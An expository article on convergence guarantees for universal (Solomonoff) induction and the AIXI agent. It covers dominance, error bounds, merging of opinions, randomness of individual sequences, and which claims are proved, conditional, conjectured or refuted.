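# Convergence guarantees for AI agents based on universal induction: what is proved and what is conjectured

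## Universal induction, the agent built on it, and the parts of a convergence claim

Universal induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It takes every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives simple hypotheses more weight than complicated ones, and shifts the weights as data arrive. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, Leonid Levin made the mathematics rigorous around 1970, and Solomonoff proved its main convergence result in 1978. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting by defining AIXI, an idealised agent that he treated at length in a 2005 book.

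No computer can run the predictor or the agent exactly. People study them because they are among the most general learners anyone has defined, and because they make it possible to ask precisely whether a learner with unlimited computation and enough data ends up right. That question is hard even to state for a practical system. A convergence guarantee is a proof that the learner does end up right, for some exact meaning of "end up" and "right". The predictor has such a guarantee, but whether the agent has one depends largely on which meaning is used.

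### Predicting a sequence

Suppose a source has produced the ten bits 0101010101 and we want to forecast the next one. We consider two hypotheses, that the bits alternate forever and that a fair coin decides each bit. The coin starts with weight 1/2 and alternation with weight 1/4 (the remaining 1/4 belongs to hypotheses left out of this example). Alternation gives the observed string probability 1, while the coin gives it 1/1024. Weight times probability is 1/4 for alternation and 1/2048 for the coin, so the odds are 512 to 1 in favor of alternation. The coin hypothesis still contributes to the combined forecast, but only slightly, so the forecast gives a probability of about 99.9% that the next bit is 0.

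Universal induction does the same sum over a much longer list, whose natural entries are probability measures. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a measure $\mu$ on binary sequences by requiring that the empty string have probability 1 and that $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$ for every finite string $x$, so the probability of $x$ is divided in full between its two continuations. A fair coin has $\mu(x)=2^{-t}$ for every string $x$ of length $t$. A measure is computable if a program can calculate its values to any precision. A program that prints 010101… corresponds to a computable measure that puts all its probability on that sequence, and any random source with computable probabilities also corresponds to a computable measure.

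There are only countably many programs, so one can give every computable measure a positive weight and add them up. However, no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. If one could, a second program could compute the weighted sum and always output the next bit that the sum gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence would be computable, so its measure would be on the list, but the sum's predictions would never converge to it. Sterkenburg traces this diagonal argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

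Levin's framework avoids the contradiction by admitting hypotheses whose programs may stall. For example, a machine might read coin flips as input and write output bits that it can never erase. For some inputs it may write 01 and then run forever without writing another bit. The probability that the output begins with 01 is then larger than the probabilities for 010 and 011 combined. A function $\nu$ with $\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x)$ is called a semimeasure. A program cannot in general compute the values of the semimeasures that such machines define, but it can approximate those values from below, and it can list all of these semimeasures. The drawback is that some of the hypotheses allow the data to stop.

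The weights come from Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal machine, that is, one that can run the programs of every other machine. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts. A million alternating bits have a very short program; a million coin flips almost always have none much shorter than a million bits. For a hypothesis $\nu$, $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of its position in the list. The universal mixture is then

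$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) credits a second construction to Solomonoff's original paper. In this construction, a universal machine receives fair coin flips as input, and $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with $x$. The two constructions give the same class of mixtures, up to the exact choice of weights.

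Now suppose the true source is some computable measure $\mu$. It appears as one term in the sum, and no term is negative. Throw all the other terms away and what remains is the dominance inequality:

$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)\qquad\text{for every finite string }x.$$

That is the whole proof. The inequality is powerful because the constant $2^{-K(\mu)}$ depends neither on $x$ nor on its length. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns it into

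$$-\log M(x)\;\le\;-\log\mu(x)+K(\mu).$$

The left side is the total loss of $M$ on $x$, where the loss of each forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The total loss of $M$ therefore exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true distribution $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long $x$ is. The expected extra loss at each step is never negative, so errors of a fixed size cannot continue forever if the total is finite. The bound on prediction error follows from this.

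Dominance also limits how much weight the true hypothesis can lose. After the data $x$, the weight of the true hypothesis $\mu$ is $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)/M(x)$. If the source is deterministic, $\mu(x)=1$ along the actual sequence and $M(x)$ is at most 1, so the weight never falls below its starting value. If the source is random, the weight can rise and fall, but with probability 1 it does not shrink to zero. Nearly every convergence proof for universal predictors and agents uses one of these two consequences of dominance. When a proof fails for agents, dominance usually still holds, and the failure comes from what the agent gets to observe.

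Sterkenburg argues that dominance makes the predictor reliable, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity, or Occam's razor, adds. Any other set of positive weights over the same list also yields dominance, with a different constant. The constant matters for finite data, and it depends on the universal machine. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large for a badly chosen pair of machines. Limit results for prediction still hold under a strange choice of machine, but a guarantee about the first thousand bits may not.

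### From prediction to action

Unlike a forecaster, an agent affects what it observes. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. In Leike's example, a robot's actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations are camera and sensor readings, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

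The history $h$ is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps each history to the next action, possibly at random. An environment gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. These probabilities may depend on the entire history, and some mistakes may be irreversible. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's percept probabilities, so two agents with different policies can collect entirely different data in the same environment.

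The agent wants reward, and it wants reward soon. Under geometric discounting, a reward that lies $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now, for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ from history $h$ onward is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\;\middle|\;h\,\right],$$

where the expectation assumes that the agent follows $\pi$ in $\mu$. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Note that the discounting starts afresh at each step $t$. This matters more than it looks. If we measured everything from the first step, all rewards after step 1,000 would be worth next to nothing, and any two policies would "converge" in value for a reason that has nothing to do with learning. The best value that any policy can reach in $\mu$ from $h$ is $V^{*}_{\mu}(h)$.

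The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discounted weight. For geometric discounting it is the smallest $k$ with $\gamma^k\le\varepsilon$, which does not depend on the agent's age. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is 459 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ and 44 for $\gamma=0.9$. Under other discounts the horizon can grow with age. If the reward at step $t$ has weight $1/t^2$, for example, an agent of age $t$ has a 1% horizon of about $99t$ steps. Some convergence results for agents hold only when the horizon grows, and others only when it does not grow too fast.

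To build AIXI, repeat the mixture construction with environments in place of sequences. Write $\xi$ for the sum over all environments $\nu$ in the list, each with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, of the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts when the agent supplies the actions. Dominance carries over with the same one-line proof. Let $\xi(e\mid h,a)$ be the probability that the mixture gives to percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$. AIXI's action at step $t$ is

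$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V^{*}_{\xi}(hae)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward contained in $e$, and $hae$ is the history with this action and percept added.

For each possible action, the agent considers every percept that might follow. It scores each percept by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards, still treating the mixture as the true environment. It then weights each score by the probability the mixture assigns to that percept, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total, breaking ties arbitrarily. The term $V^{*}_{\xi}$ expands in the same way, so the calculation alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over percepts at each future step.

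The formula has no separate term for curiosity. Its later steps use the mixture updated on the new percept, so AIXI takes into account what it would learn from an experiment, but only insofar as it expects the learning to increase its reward. Because $\xi$ is a semimeasure, its probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one, and the missing probability contributes no reward.

The original version was slightly different. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts from an agent that knows the true environment $\mu$ and maximises its expected total reward over a fixed lifetime, without discounting. It then replaces $\mu$ with $\xi$. If $\mu$ is known, the agent's policy is optimal by definition, so everything difficult about AIXI comes from this substitution. A convergence theorem would have to show that, after enough experience, using $\xi$ instead of $\mu$ no longer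 reduces the agent's expected reward.

### What a convergence claim has to specify

Theaim that an agent "learns its environment" is too vague to prove or refute, most basically because it leaves out which quantity converges. For a predictor, this is usually the gap between the probability $M$ gives for the next symbol and the true probability. For an agent, two gaps are easy to confuse. The first, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}$, is the error in the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do. The second, $V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}$, is how far that policy falls short of the best one, and notions of optimality for agents concern this gap. The first gap can be zero even when the second is not, since an agent can accurately estimate the value of a mediocre policy.

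The claim must also name a class of environments. The class of all computable environments includes some with traps that no agent can escape. A much narrower class consists of Markov decision processes with finitely many states, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. A correct theorem about the narrower class may imply nothing about the broader one.

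A convergence claim also needs a mode of convergence, because the gap is random. The gap converges to zero almost surely if, with probability 1, the actual sequence of gaps tends to zero. It converges in mean if its expected size tends to zero, and in probability if, for any positive tolerance, the chance that the gap at step $t$ exceeds the tolerance tends to zero. Almost sure convergence and convergence in mean each imply convergence in probability. Since values lie between 0 and 1, convergence in probability also implies convergence in mean, so for agents the distinction that matters is between "almost surely" and "in mean".

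Convergence in mean does not imply convergence with probability 1. Suppose a learner makes an error of size 1 at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently at each step. Its expected error tends to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with probability 1 the learner makes infinitely many errors.

Convergence on time average is more forgiving in a different way. Consider the sequence with a 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else:

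1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, …

Suppose a sequence has 1s at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0s elsewhere. Its average is 4/8 after 8 terms, 11/1,024 (about 1%) after 1,024 terms, and about 0.00002 after a million or so. The average tends to zero, but the sequence itself does not, because another 1 always lies ahead. If the 1s are steps at which an agent acts as badly as possible, a guarantee on the time average permits such steps forever, provided they become rare. Leike describes a predictor with this flaw, from work by Daniil Ryabko and Hutter. The data are all 1s, but the predictor still falls back to even odds at infinitely many steps, spaced ever more widely.

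Convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For example, a gap that stays at 1 for the first $10^{100}$ steps and is 0 afterwards converges to zero in every mode just described. A stronger claim would bound the total error, or the number of steps before the gap stays below some tolerance. Dominance gives the predictor a bound on total error in terms of $K(\mu)$, but agents mostly lack such bounds.

Finally, a convergence claim about an agent must include the policy that generated the history along which the gap shrinks. A predictor's forecasts don't affect the data it receives, but an agent's actions can. An agent that never opens a certain door may predict everything it sees flawlessly and still be wrong about what is behind the door. According to Leike, one well-known theorem in Hutter's 2005 book has been "a source of great confusion" because its statement was not explicit on this point.

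Once these parts are specified, statements about universal agents fall into four groups: theorems, conditional theorems, conjectures and refuted conjectures. A theorem has a proof from assumptions that hold in the setting under discussion. For example, Leike proves that for every environment $\mu$ in the agent's class and every policy $\pi$, the error $V^{\pi}_{\xi}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ tends to zero almost surely along the history that $\pi$ generates in $\mu$. This theorem specifies the quantity, class, mode and history, but not the speed of convergence.

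A conditional theorem also has a valid proof, but its hypothesis may be unproved or false in the case we care about. The theorem that caused the confusion is conditional. Its hypothesis is that some sequence of policies approaches the best possible value in every environment of the class, measured along the history that the mixture-maximising agent generates. Its conclusion is that this agent also approaches the best possible value. The theorem is useful only if the hypothesis holds.

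A conjecture is a statement that someone proposes without a proof, perhaps with good reasons. Hutter wrote that there are "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. This claim is closer to a conjecture than to a theorem, and whether it is true depends on how intelligence is formally defined.

A conjecture is refuted when its negation is proved. For example, Leike presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau that refutes the conjecture that AIXI's value would approach the best possible value in every computable environment. The theorem also shows that the supposition of the conditional result is false for that class, because its conclusion is false there. The refutation applies only to this agent, class of environments and mode of convergence. If any of these changes, the question is open again until someone proves something about the new version.

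## The convergence theorem for prediction

Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 concerns a binary sequence whose bits come from a computable measure $\mu$. Before each bit, the universal mixture $M$ gives a probability that the bit will be 1, and a forecaster who knew $\mu$ would give the true probability. Take the difference between the two, square it, average over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce, and add up the results over all steps. The theorem puts a ceiling on the total:

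$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\,K(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the first $t-1$ bits, $M(1\mid x)$ for $M(x1)/M(x)$, and $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ for the average under $\mu$. The theorem puts a finite bound on the expected sum of $M$'s squared errors over the whole sequence. The sum itself is therefore finite with probability 1, so the individual errors converge to zero almost surely. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

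### The derivation

The proof starts from the logarithmic form of dominance, here with natural logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

This bound holds for every string, so it also holds for the average over the strings of length $n$ that $\mu$ produces. That average is the expected log-loss gap between $M$ and the forecaster who knows $\mu$.

Next, the chain rule splits the gap into steps. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Write $d_t$ for the expected log-loss gap at step $t$, given the bits so far:

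$$d_t=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\mu(b\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(b\mid x_{<t})}{M(b\mid x_{<t})},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu[d_t]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

(If $M$ gives the empty string a probability below 1, the sum on the left is smaller still.)

What remains is to turn a gap in log loss into a gap in probability. Pinsker's inequality does this. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, then

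$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\ge\;2(p-q)^2 .$$

For a fair coin and a forecast of 0.6, the left side is about 0.0204 and the right side is 0.02, so the inequality is nearly tight in this case. Applying it at every step bounds twice the summed squared error by $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Dividing by two gives the theorem.

$M$ is only a semimeasure, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) distinguishes reading the missing probability as a real chance that the sequence ends from reading it as a defect of the predictor. The proof works under either reading. If $M$ gives the 0 less than $1-q$, its log loss on a 0 is higher, so the left side of Pinsker's inequality is larger and the inequality still holds.

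The proof in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (2020) runs the same way and uses no fact about $M$ except dominance. The theorem is therefore far more general than its setting. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proves it for any finite alphabet and any countable class of measures that contains $\mu$. The logarithm of 1 over the prior weight of $\mu$ takes the place of $K(\mu)\ln 2$. (He adds up the squared errors for every symbol, which for two symbols counts each error twice, so the factor ½ disappears.)

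### A source with a 100-bit description

Suppose $K(\mu)=100$ bits. The expected total squared error is then at most $\tfrac12\cdot100\cdot\ln 2\approx34.7$. Each step at which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,466. The limit is about 139 for errors above 0.5 and about 347,000 for errors above 0.01.

For a deterministic source, $M$ should give the next bit a probability near 1. The error at each step is the amount by which this probability falls short of 1, and the log loss at that step is at least as large. Since the total log loss is at most $100\ln 2\approx69.3$, at most 693 steps can have an error above 0.1. This bound holds outright, not only in expectation. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) say in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that on a computable sequence, the error at step $t$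 is below $1/t$ for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

The theorem bounds the total prediction error but doesn't determine when the errors occur. Consider a source that prints 0s until step $10^{10^{10}}$ and 1s from then on. The switching time has a short description, so the source is simple and the bound on total error is small. The forecasts look perfect for longer than any experiment could run, and then $M$ assigns very little probability to the first 1. Even after a billion good forecasts, an observer can't conclude that the large errors are over.

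The budget also depends on the universal machine. Suppose we switch to a machine that needs a 200-bit interpreter to run the old machine's programs, and the source's complexity rises from 100 to 300 bits as a result. The budget then rises from 34.7 to about 104, and the bound on the number of steps with an error above 0.1 rises from 3,466 to about 10,397.

The method that Young (2026) proposes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* comes close to learning the machine from data. It averages over universal machines and shifts the weights as it processes a training set. But Young also proves that the predictors obtained this way form exactly the class of ordinary universal mixtures, so the arbitrary choice of a machine becomes an arbitrary choice of starting weights over machines. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, recounts the usual reply to the problem, which is that the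 choice eventually stops mattering because priors built on different machines converge as data accumulate. For a computable source $\mu$, this follows from the theorem, since each of them converges to $\mu$.

The theorem is also limited for rare events, because it controls the difference between two probabilities, and their ratio can be large even when the difference is small. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses. The true source produces a 1 at step $t$ with probability $\tfrac12t^{-3}$, and the rival hypothesis gives it probability $\tfrac12t^{-2}$. With a probability of about 45%, the true source never produces a 1. In that case the data never rule out the rival, because a long run of 0s fits both hypotheses well. If the two start with equal weight, then after 999 zeros the mixture overstates the chance of a 1 by a factor of more than 400, although its probability differs from the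 true one by less than one in a million. The factor keeps growing with $t$. Hutter proves that the ratio tends to 1 for the bits that actually occur, but it need not do so for bits that could have occurred and didn't.

### Wrong guesses and other losses

Often we need a decision and not a probability. The simplest decision is to guess whichever bit looks likelier. Let $E$ be the expected number of wrong guesses, over some stretch of the sequence, by a predictor that knows $\mu$. No predictor can expect to do better. Write $D$ for $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Hutter proves that a predictor guessing by the mixture expects at most

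$$E+D+\sqrt{4ED+D^2}$$

wrong guesses. The excess over $E$ grows only like $\sqrt E$, so as a fraction of $E$ it tends to zero. For the 100-bit source, $D$ is 69.3. If the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, the mixture makes at most about 1,736 more, or 17%. If the informed predictor makes a million, the excess is at most about 16,720, or 1.7%.

Earlier, Neri Merhav and Meir Feder proved a bound of $\sqrt{2nD}$ on the excess, where $n$ is the number of steps. If the informed predictor errs on 1% of a million steps, their bound allows 11,774 extra errors, while Hutter's allows 1,736. Hutter's bound improves on theirs most when the source is nearly predictable.

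If the source is deterministic, we can bound the number of errors more simply. Whenever $M$ guesses wrong, it gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of log loss. The total log loss is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, so on a source with $K(\mu) = 100$, $M$ makes at most 100 wrong guesses over the whole sequence. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber state that the number of errors on a computable sequence is on the order of its complexity in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007).

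Hutter's bound covers any loss between 0 and 1 and any action the predictor may choose, on his stated condition that the action does not influence the environment. Taking an umbrella, for example, meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather. The actions of an agent like AIXI do change what happens next, so the bound does not apply to them.

### Agreement about the whole future

So far the guarantee covers only one bit at a time. Planning requires forecasts about longer stretches, and forecasts about the future as a whole can remain completely wrong even when every next-bit forecast converges.

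Suppose the source prints only 0s and, at each step $t \ge 2$, a predictor gives probability $1/t$ to the next bit being 1. Its next-bit error tends to zero, and the sum of its squared errors is finite, about 0.64. But the probability it gives to every bit from step $t$ onward being 0 is the product $(1-\tfrac1t)(1-\tfrac1{t+1})\cdots$, which is zero for any starting step. So even after a billion 0s, the predictor wrongly gives probability 1 to a 1 eventually appearing.

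In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that rules out this kind of failure under a mild condition. Suppose every event with positive probability under one probability measure also has positive probability under a second. Then, with probability 1 under the first measure, the largest difference between the probabilities the two measures assign to any future event tends to zero as data accumulate. This convergence is called merging of opinions. Future events here include those that depend on infinitely many bits, such as "no 1 ever appears again". The bad predictor above fails the condition because it gives probability zero to the all-0 sequence, which has probability 1 under the true source.

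Dominance supplies the condition for convergence, and the full proof is short when the source is deterministic. As the observed string grows, $M(x_{1:n})$ never increases, and dominance keeps it at or above $2^{-K(\mu)}$. It therefore converges to a positive limit $L$. After $n$ bits, the probability that $M$ assigns to the entire remaining future is $L/M(x_{1:n})$, which tends to 1.

When the source is random, the argument uses the ratio $M(x)/\mu(x)$. Under $\mu$, the expected value of the ratio after the next bit is never higher than its present value, and a nonnegative quantity with this property converges with probability 1. Dominance again keeps the limit away from zero. Once the ratio stops changing, $M$ and $\mu$ must nearly agree about how the string continues, since any disagreement would change it. Sterkenburg proves the reliability of Bayesian mixtures directly from the Blackwell–Dubins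 theorem, without mentioning squared errors. Leike states that $M$ itself merges in this strong sense with every computable measure.

Convergence over the whole future comes without a rate, but the derivation above still gives one for a fixed number $h$ of future bits. Summing the step-by-step gaps over each block of $h$ bits makes the bound on their total $h$ times as large. On the 100-bit source, the expected number of times at which some event in the next ten bits gets a probability that is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 34,660. This bound grows without limit as $h$ grows, so it gives no information about the whole future. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) notes that convergence over an unbounded horizon can be slow. He expects it to be reasonably fast if the horizon grows slowly, and he lists proving this as an open problem. The question matters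 for AIXI, which plans many steps ahead.

### Errors at simply describable times

A finite budget is compatible with occasional poor forecasts, and for $M$ these have a pattern. Let $x$ be a computable sequence, and write $\bar x_t$ for the wrong bit at step $t$. Then

$$M(\bar x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\ge\;c\cdot2^{-K(t)},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on $x$ but not on $t$. (Hutter writes the inequality without the constant.) To see why it holds, consider a program that prints the first $t-1$ bits of $x$ correctly and then prints the wrong one. It has to contain a description of $x$ and a description of $t$, so it needs only $K(t)$ bits plus a fixed number. The hypothesis "everything as before, until step $t$" is therefore in the mixture with a weight of at least $c\cdot2^{-K(t)}$, and nothing that happens before step $t$ counts against it.

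For most times $t$, the floor $2^{-K(t)}$ is very low. A typical number of about 1,000 binary digits has no description much shorter than 1,000 bits, but $2^{1000}$ has a very short one, as does any other number that a few symbols can define. At such steps $M$ must assign far more probability to an unexpected symbol than at neighboring steps. The floor has a finite sum over all $t$, as the bound on total error requires, but it falls to zero more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum. Therefore, no computable sequence of errors with a finite sum can describe how fast $M$ converges.

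One might object that this has more to do with the missing probability in $M$ than with induction. Hutter himself remarks that the easiest proof exploits the defect. The natural test is the normalized predictor, which Solomonoff preferred. It rescales the two forecasts at each step so that they add up to 1:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)} .$$

Hutter conjectured in 2009 that a similar lower bound holds for $M_{\text{norm}}$, which would mean that the slow rate is not an artifact. No later paper seems to have addressed the conjecture by name. The published version of *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* places it second to last in a rough ranking by importance.

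The inequality as Hutter printed it does hold for $M_{\text{norm}}$, however. The denominator $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is never larger than $M(x)$, so normalizing never lowers the probability of the wrong bit, and any lower bound on that probability under $M$ also holds under $M_{\text{norm}}$. The argument doesn't rely on the defect anyway, because the program described above never stalls. Hutter was therefore right about computable sequences. A version for random sources, where neither bit is simply wrong, would need a separate statement and proof.

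### Sources that no program describes

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptional sequences. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2004) shows that, for at least some choices of $M$, these include sequences that count as random by a standard definition. A larger restriction is that $\mu$ must be computable. Otherwise $\mu$ is not on the list of hypotheses, so the sum defining $M$ has no $\mu$ term from which to derive dominance, and the proof does not apply.

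The guarantee can fail completely when the sequence is not computable. Putnam's diagonal construction, applied to $M$, yields a sequence in which $M$ gives every bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its forecasts never converge to the truth. This sequence would be a counterexample to the theorem if $M$ were computable, but $M$ is not, and so neither is the sequence. Believing that the theorem covers every sequence we could meet requires believing that nature is computable, a stance that Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate.

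Leike notes that $M$ may converge even on some incomputable measures. A more practical case is a sequence that mixes patterned and patternless bits. Suppose the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule, but each even-numbered bit copies the one before it. A child would soon predict the even-numbered bits perfectly, but in 2009 Hutter listed it as unknown whether Solomonoff's method would too.

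*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) proves that the normalized predictor $M_{\text{norm}}$ eventually predicts any computable sub-pattern, however irregular the rest of the sequence. The unnormalized $M$ can fail, because its missing probability need not vanish on such a sequence. The result for $M_{\text{norm}}$ covers online classification, where the input features may be patternless while the labels follow a rule. The 2011 paper gave no rate of convergence and listed finding one as an open question. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) derives rates for computable patterns, including deterministic classification rules.

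### A bound that needs no true source

The log-loss inequality that follows from dominance holds even if $\mu$ is not the true source. On every string, the excess loss of $M$ over $\mu$, usually called its regret, is at most $K(\mu)$ bits. Here $\mu$ is a competing predictor, and the bound compares $M$ with every computable competitor at once. Averaging the inequality under the assumption that one competitor is the true source gives Solomonoff's theorem.

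Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that learning theory should build on the regret bound. They start from the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that data alone never favor one prediction over another. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and we have seen it send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit these data, divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0. The identity function gives the obvious guess, 0, but a cubic polynomial (in arithmetic modulo 19) also fits and gives 9. Past success with simple functions does not justify preferring them here, because expecting that success to continue is also a generalization from data. So any assumption about the source, including computability, comes from outside the data.

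Ebtekar and colleagues ask which predictors we could actually use, rather than defending such an assumption. They give the universal machine access to a store of background information $q$, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web, and write $M^q$ for the resulting mixture. Their main theorem bounds the regret of $M^q$ against a predictor with code $p$ by the information that $p$ contains about the data beyond what is in $q$, up to a constant. A predictor can therefore beat $M^q$ by a wide margin only if its code already contains a lot of information about the data that $q$ lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create such information, even with random bits.

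The new bound improves on the plain bound of $K(\mu)$ bits in two ways. First, it stays small even if a competitor's code includes endless random bits unrelated to the data. Such a competitor has infinite complexity, which makes the plain bound useless, but it contains little information about the data. Second, the choice of machine matters less. In the earlier example, a 200-bit interpreter tripled the error bound. If the interpreter is already in $q$, a program only needs to point to it. The bound still contains a constant that depends on the reference machine, but Ebtekar and colleagues say one can choose a machine that makes this constant small.

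Their case is convincing within limits. The regret bound comes earlier in the logic, holds even if an adversary picks the data, and does not require us to claim that nature is computable. But it supports only a relative claim. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that nobody can be sure $M^q$ will predict accurately; the theorem establishes only that no realistic alternative would do much better. Sterkenburg warns that a mixture's forecasts need not converge on a sequence even when those of some predictor in its pool do. A competitor that gives the correct bit at step $t$ the probability $t/(t+1)$ converges, yet its total loss after $n$ steps is $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, which grows without limit. A bound on the mixture's excess over this growing loss therefore still allows infinitely many wrong guesses. Sterkenburg also reports that for any two universal mixtures there are sequences on which their forecasts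 never converge to each other, so the reply that different priors converge holds with probability 1 under a computable source, but not on every sequence.

The choice of log loss matters too. Take again the sequence that always goes against $M$, and count $M$'s ties as wrong guesses. After $n$ steps $M$ has made $n$ wrong guesses, while one of the two predictors "always 0" and "always 1" has made at most $n/2$, so the $\sqrt E$ bound on wrong guesses fails badly. The log-loss bound still holds. A predictor that always gives even odds loses exactly $n$ bits, and $M$ loses only a constant number more.

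## A textbook convergence result that proved false

Solomonoff's theorem allows exceptions, provided that the source has probability zero of producing any of them, and it doesn't identify them. A fair coin has probability zero of producing any particular infinite sequence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence on any particular one. For some years the standard textbook stated as a theorem the stronger claim that $M$ converges on every sequence that looks like a product of the source.

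### Randomness for a single sequence

Per Martin-Löf gave the usual definition of "looks like a product of the source" in 1966. A sequence is random for $\mu$ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, such as having the right long-run frequencies. In 1973 Levin found an equivalent definition that uses $M$ itself. The sequence $\omega$ is random for $\mu$ if some constant $c$ satisfies

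$$M(\omega_{1:n})\;\le\;c\cdot\mu(\omega_{1:n})\qquad\text{for all }n,$$

where $\omega_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ bits.

The ratio $M/\mu$ compares the probability $M$ gives the data with the probability $\mu$ gives it. A fair coin produces the first $n$ bits of 010101… with probability $2^{-n}$, while $M$ gives them at least some fixed positive probability, whatever $n$ is. The ratio therefore grows without limit, so the sequence is not random for a fair coin. When the data come from $\mu$, the probability that the ratio ever exceeds $c$ is at most $1/c$, so the sequence is random for $\mu$ with probability 1.

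Dominance already keeps the ratio above $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so on a random sequence the ratio stays between two positive constants, and the total log loss of $M$ always stays within a fixed number of bits of that of $\mu$. This does not by itself prove that the forecasts eventually agree, because a running total can stay bounded without converging, as the total of +1, −1, +1, −1, … does.

### The gap in the proof

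Ming Li and Paul Vitányi stated in the 1997 edition of their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity that the ratio of $M$'s forecast to the true probability tends to 1 on precisely the random sequences, and they repeated the claim in a 2000 article. In the two-page note *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, Hutter (2003) pointed out that the proof was incomplete and offered 128 euros for a solution. The proof assumed that $M/\mu$ tends to a limit along any sequence on which it stays bounded. Nobody had proved this, and Hutter warned that it might be wrong.

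A mixture of two biased coins with equal starting weights shows how the step can fail. One coin, $\mu$, gives a 1 with probability 1/4, and the other gives a 1 with probability 3/4. On the sequence 010101…, the ratio of the mixture's probability to $\mu$'s alternates between 2/3 and 1, so the sequence counts as random for $\mu$ by the boundedness test. But the mixture's predicted probability of a 1 alternates between 3/8 and 1/2 and never approaches 1/4.

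Dominance holds in this example too, so a proof for $M$ has to use something more. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* uses a notion of randomness defined relative to any chosen mixture to make the general point that dominance alone cannot decide whether convergence holds. For classes of biased coins, Hutter reports that convergence holds when the class is dense and fails when it has gaps. If we add a fair coin to the toy mixture, the fair coin fits the alternating sequence much better than $\mu$, so the ratio grows without limit and the sequence stops counting as random. Since $M$ contains coins of every computable bias and much else, one could still hope the theorem was true.

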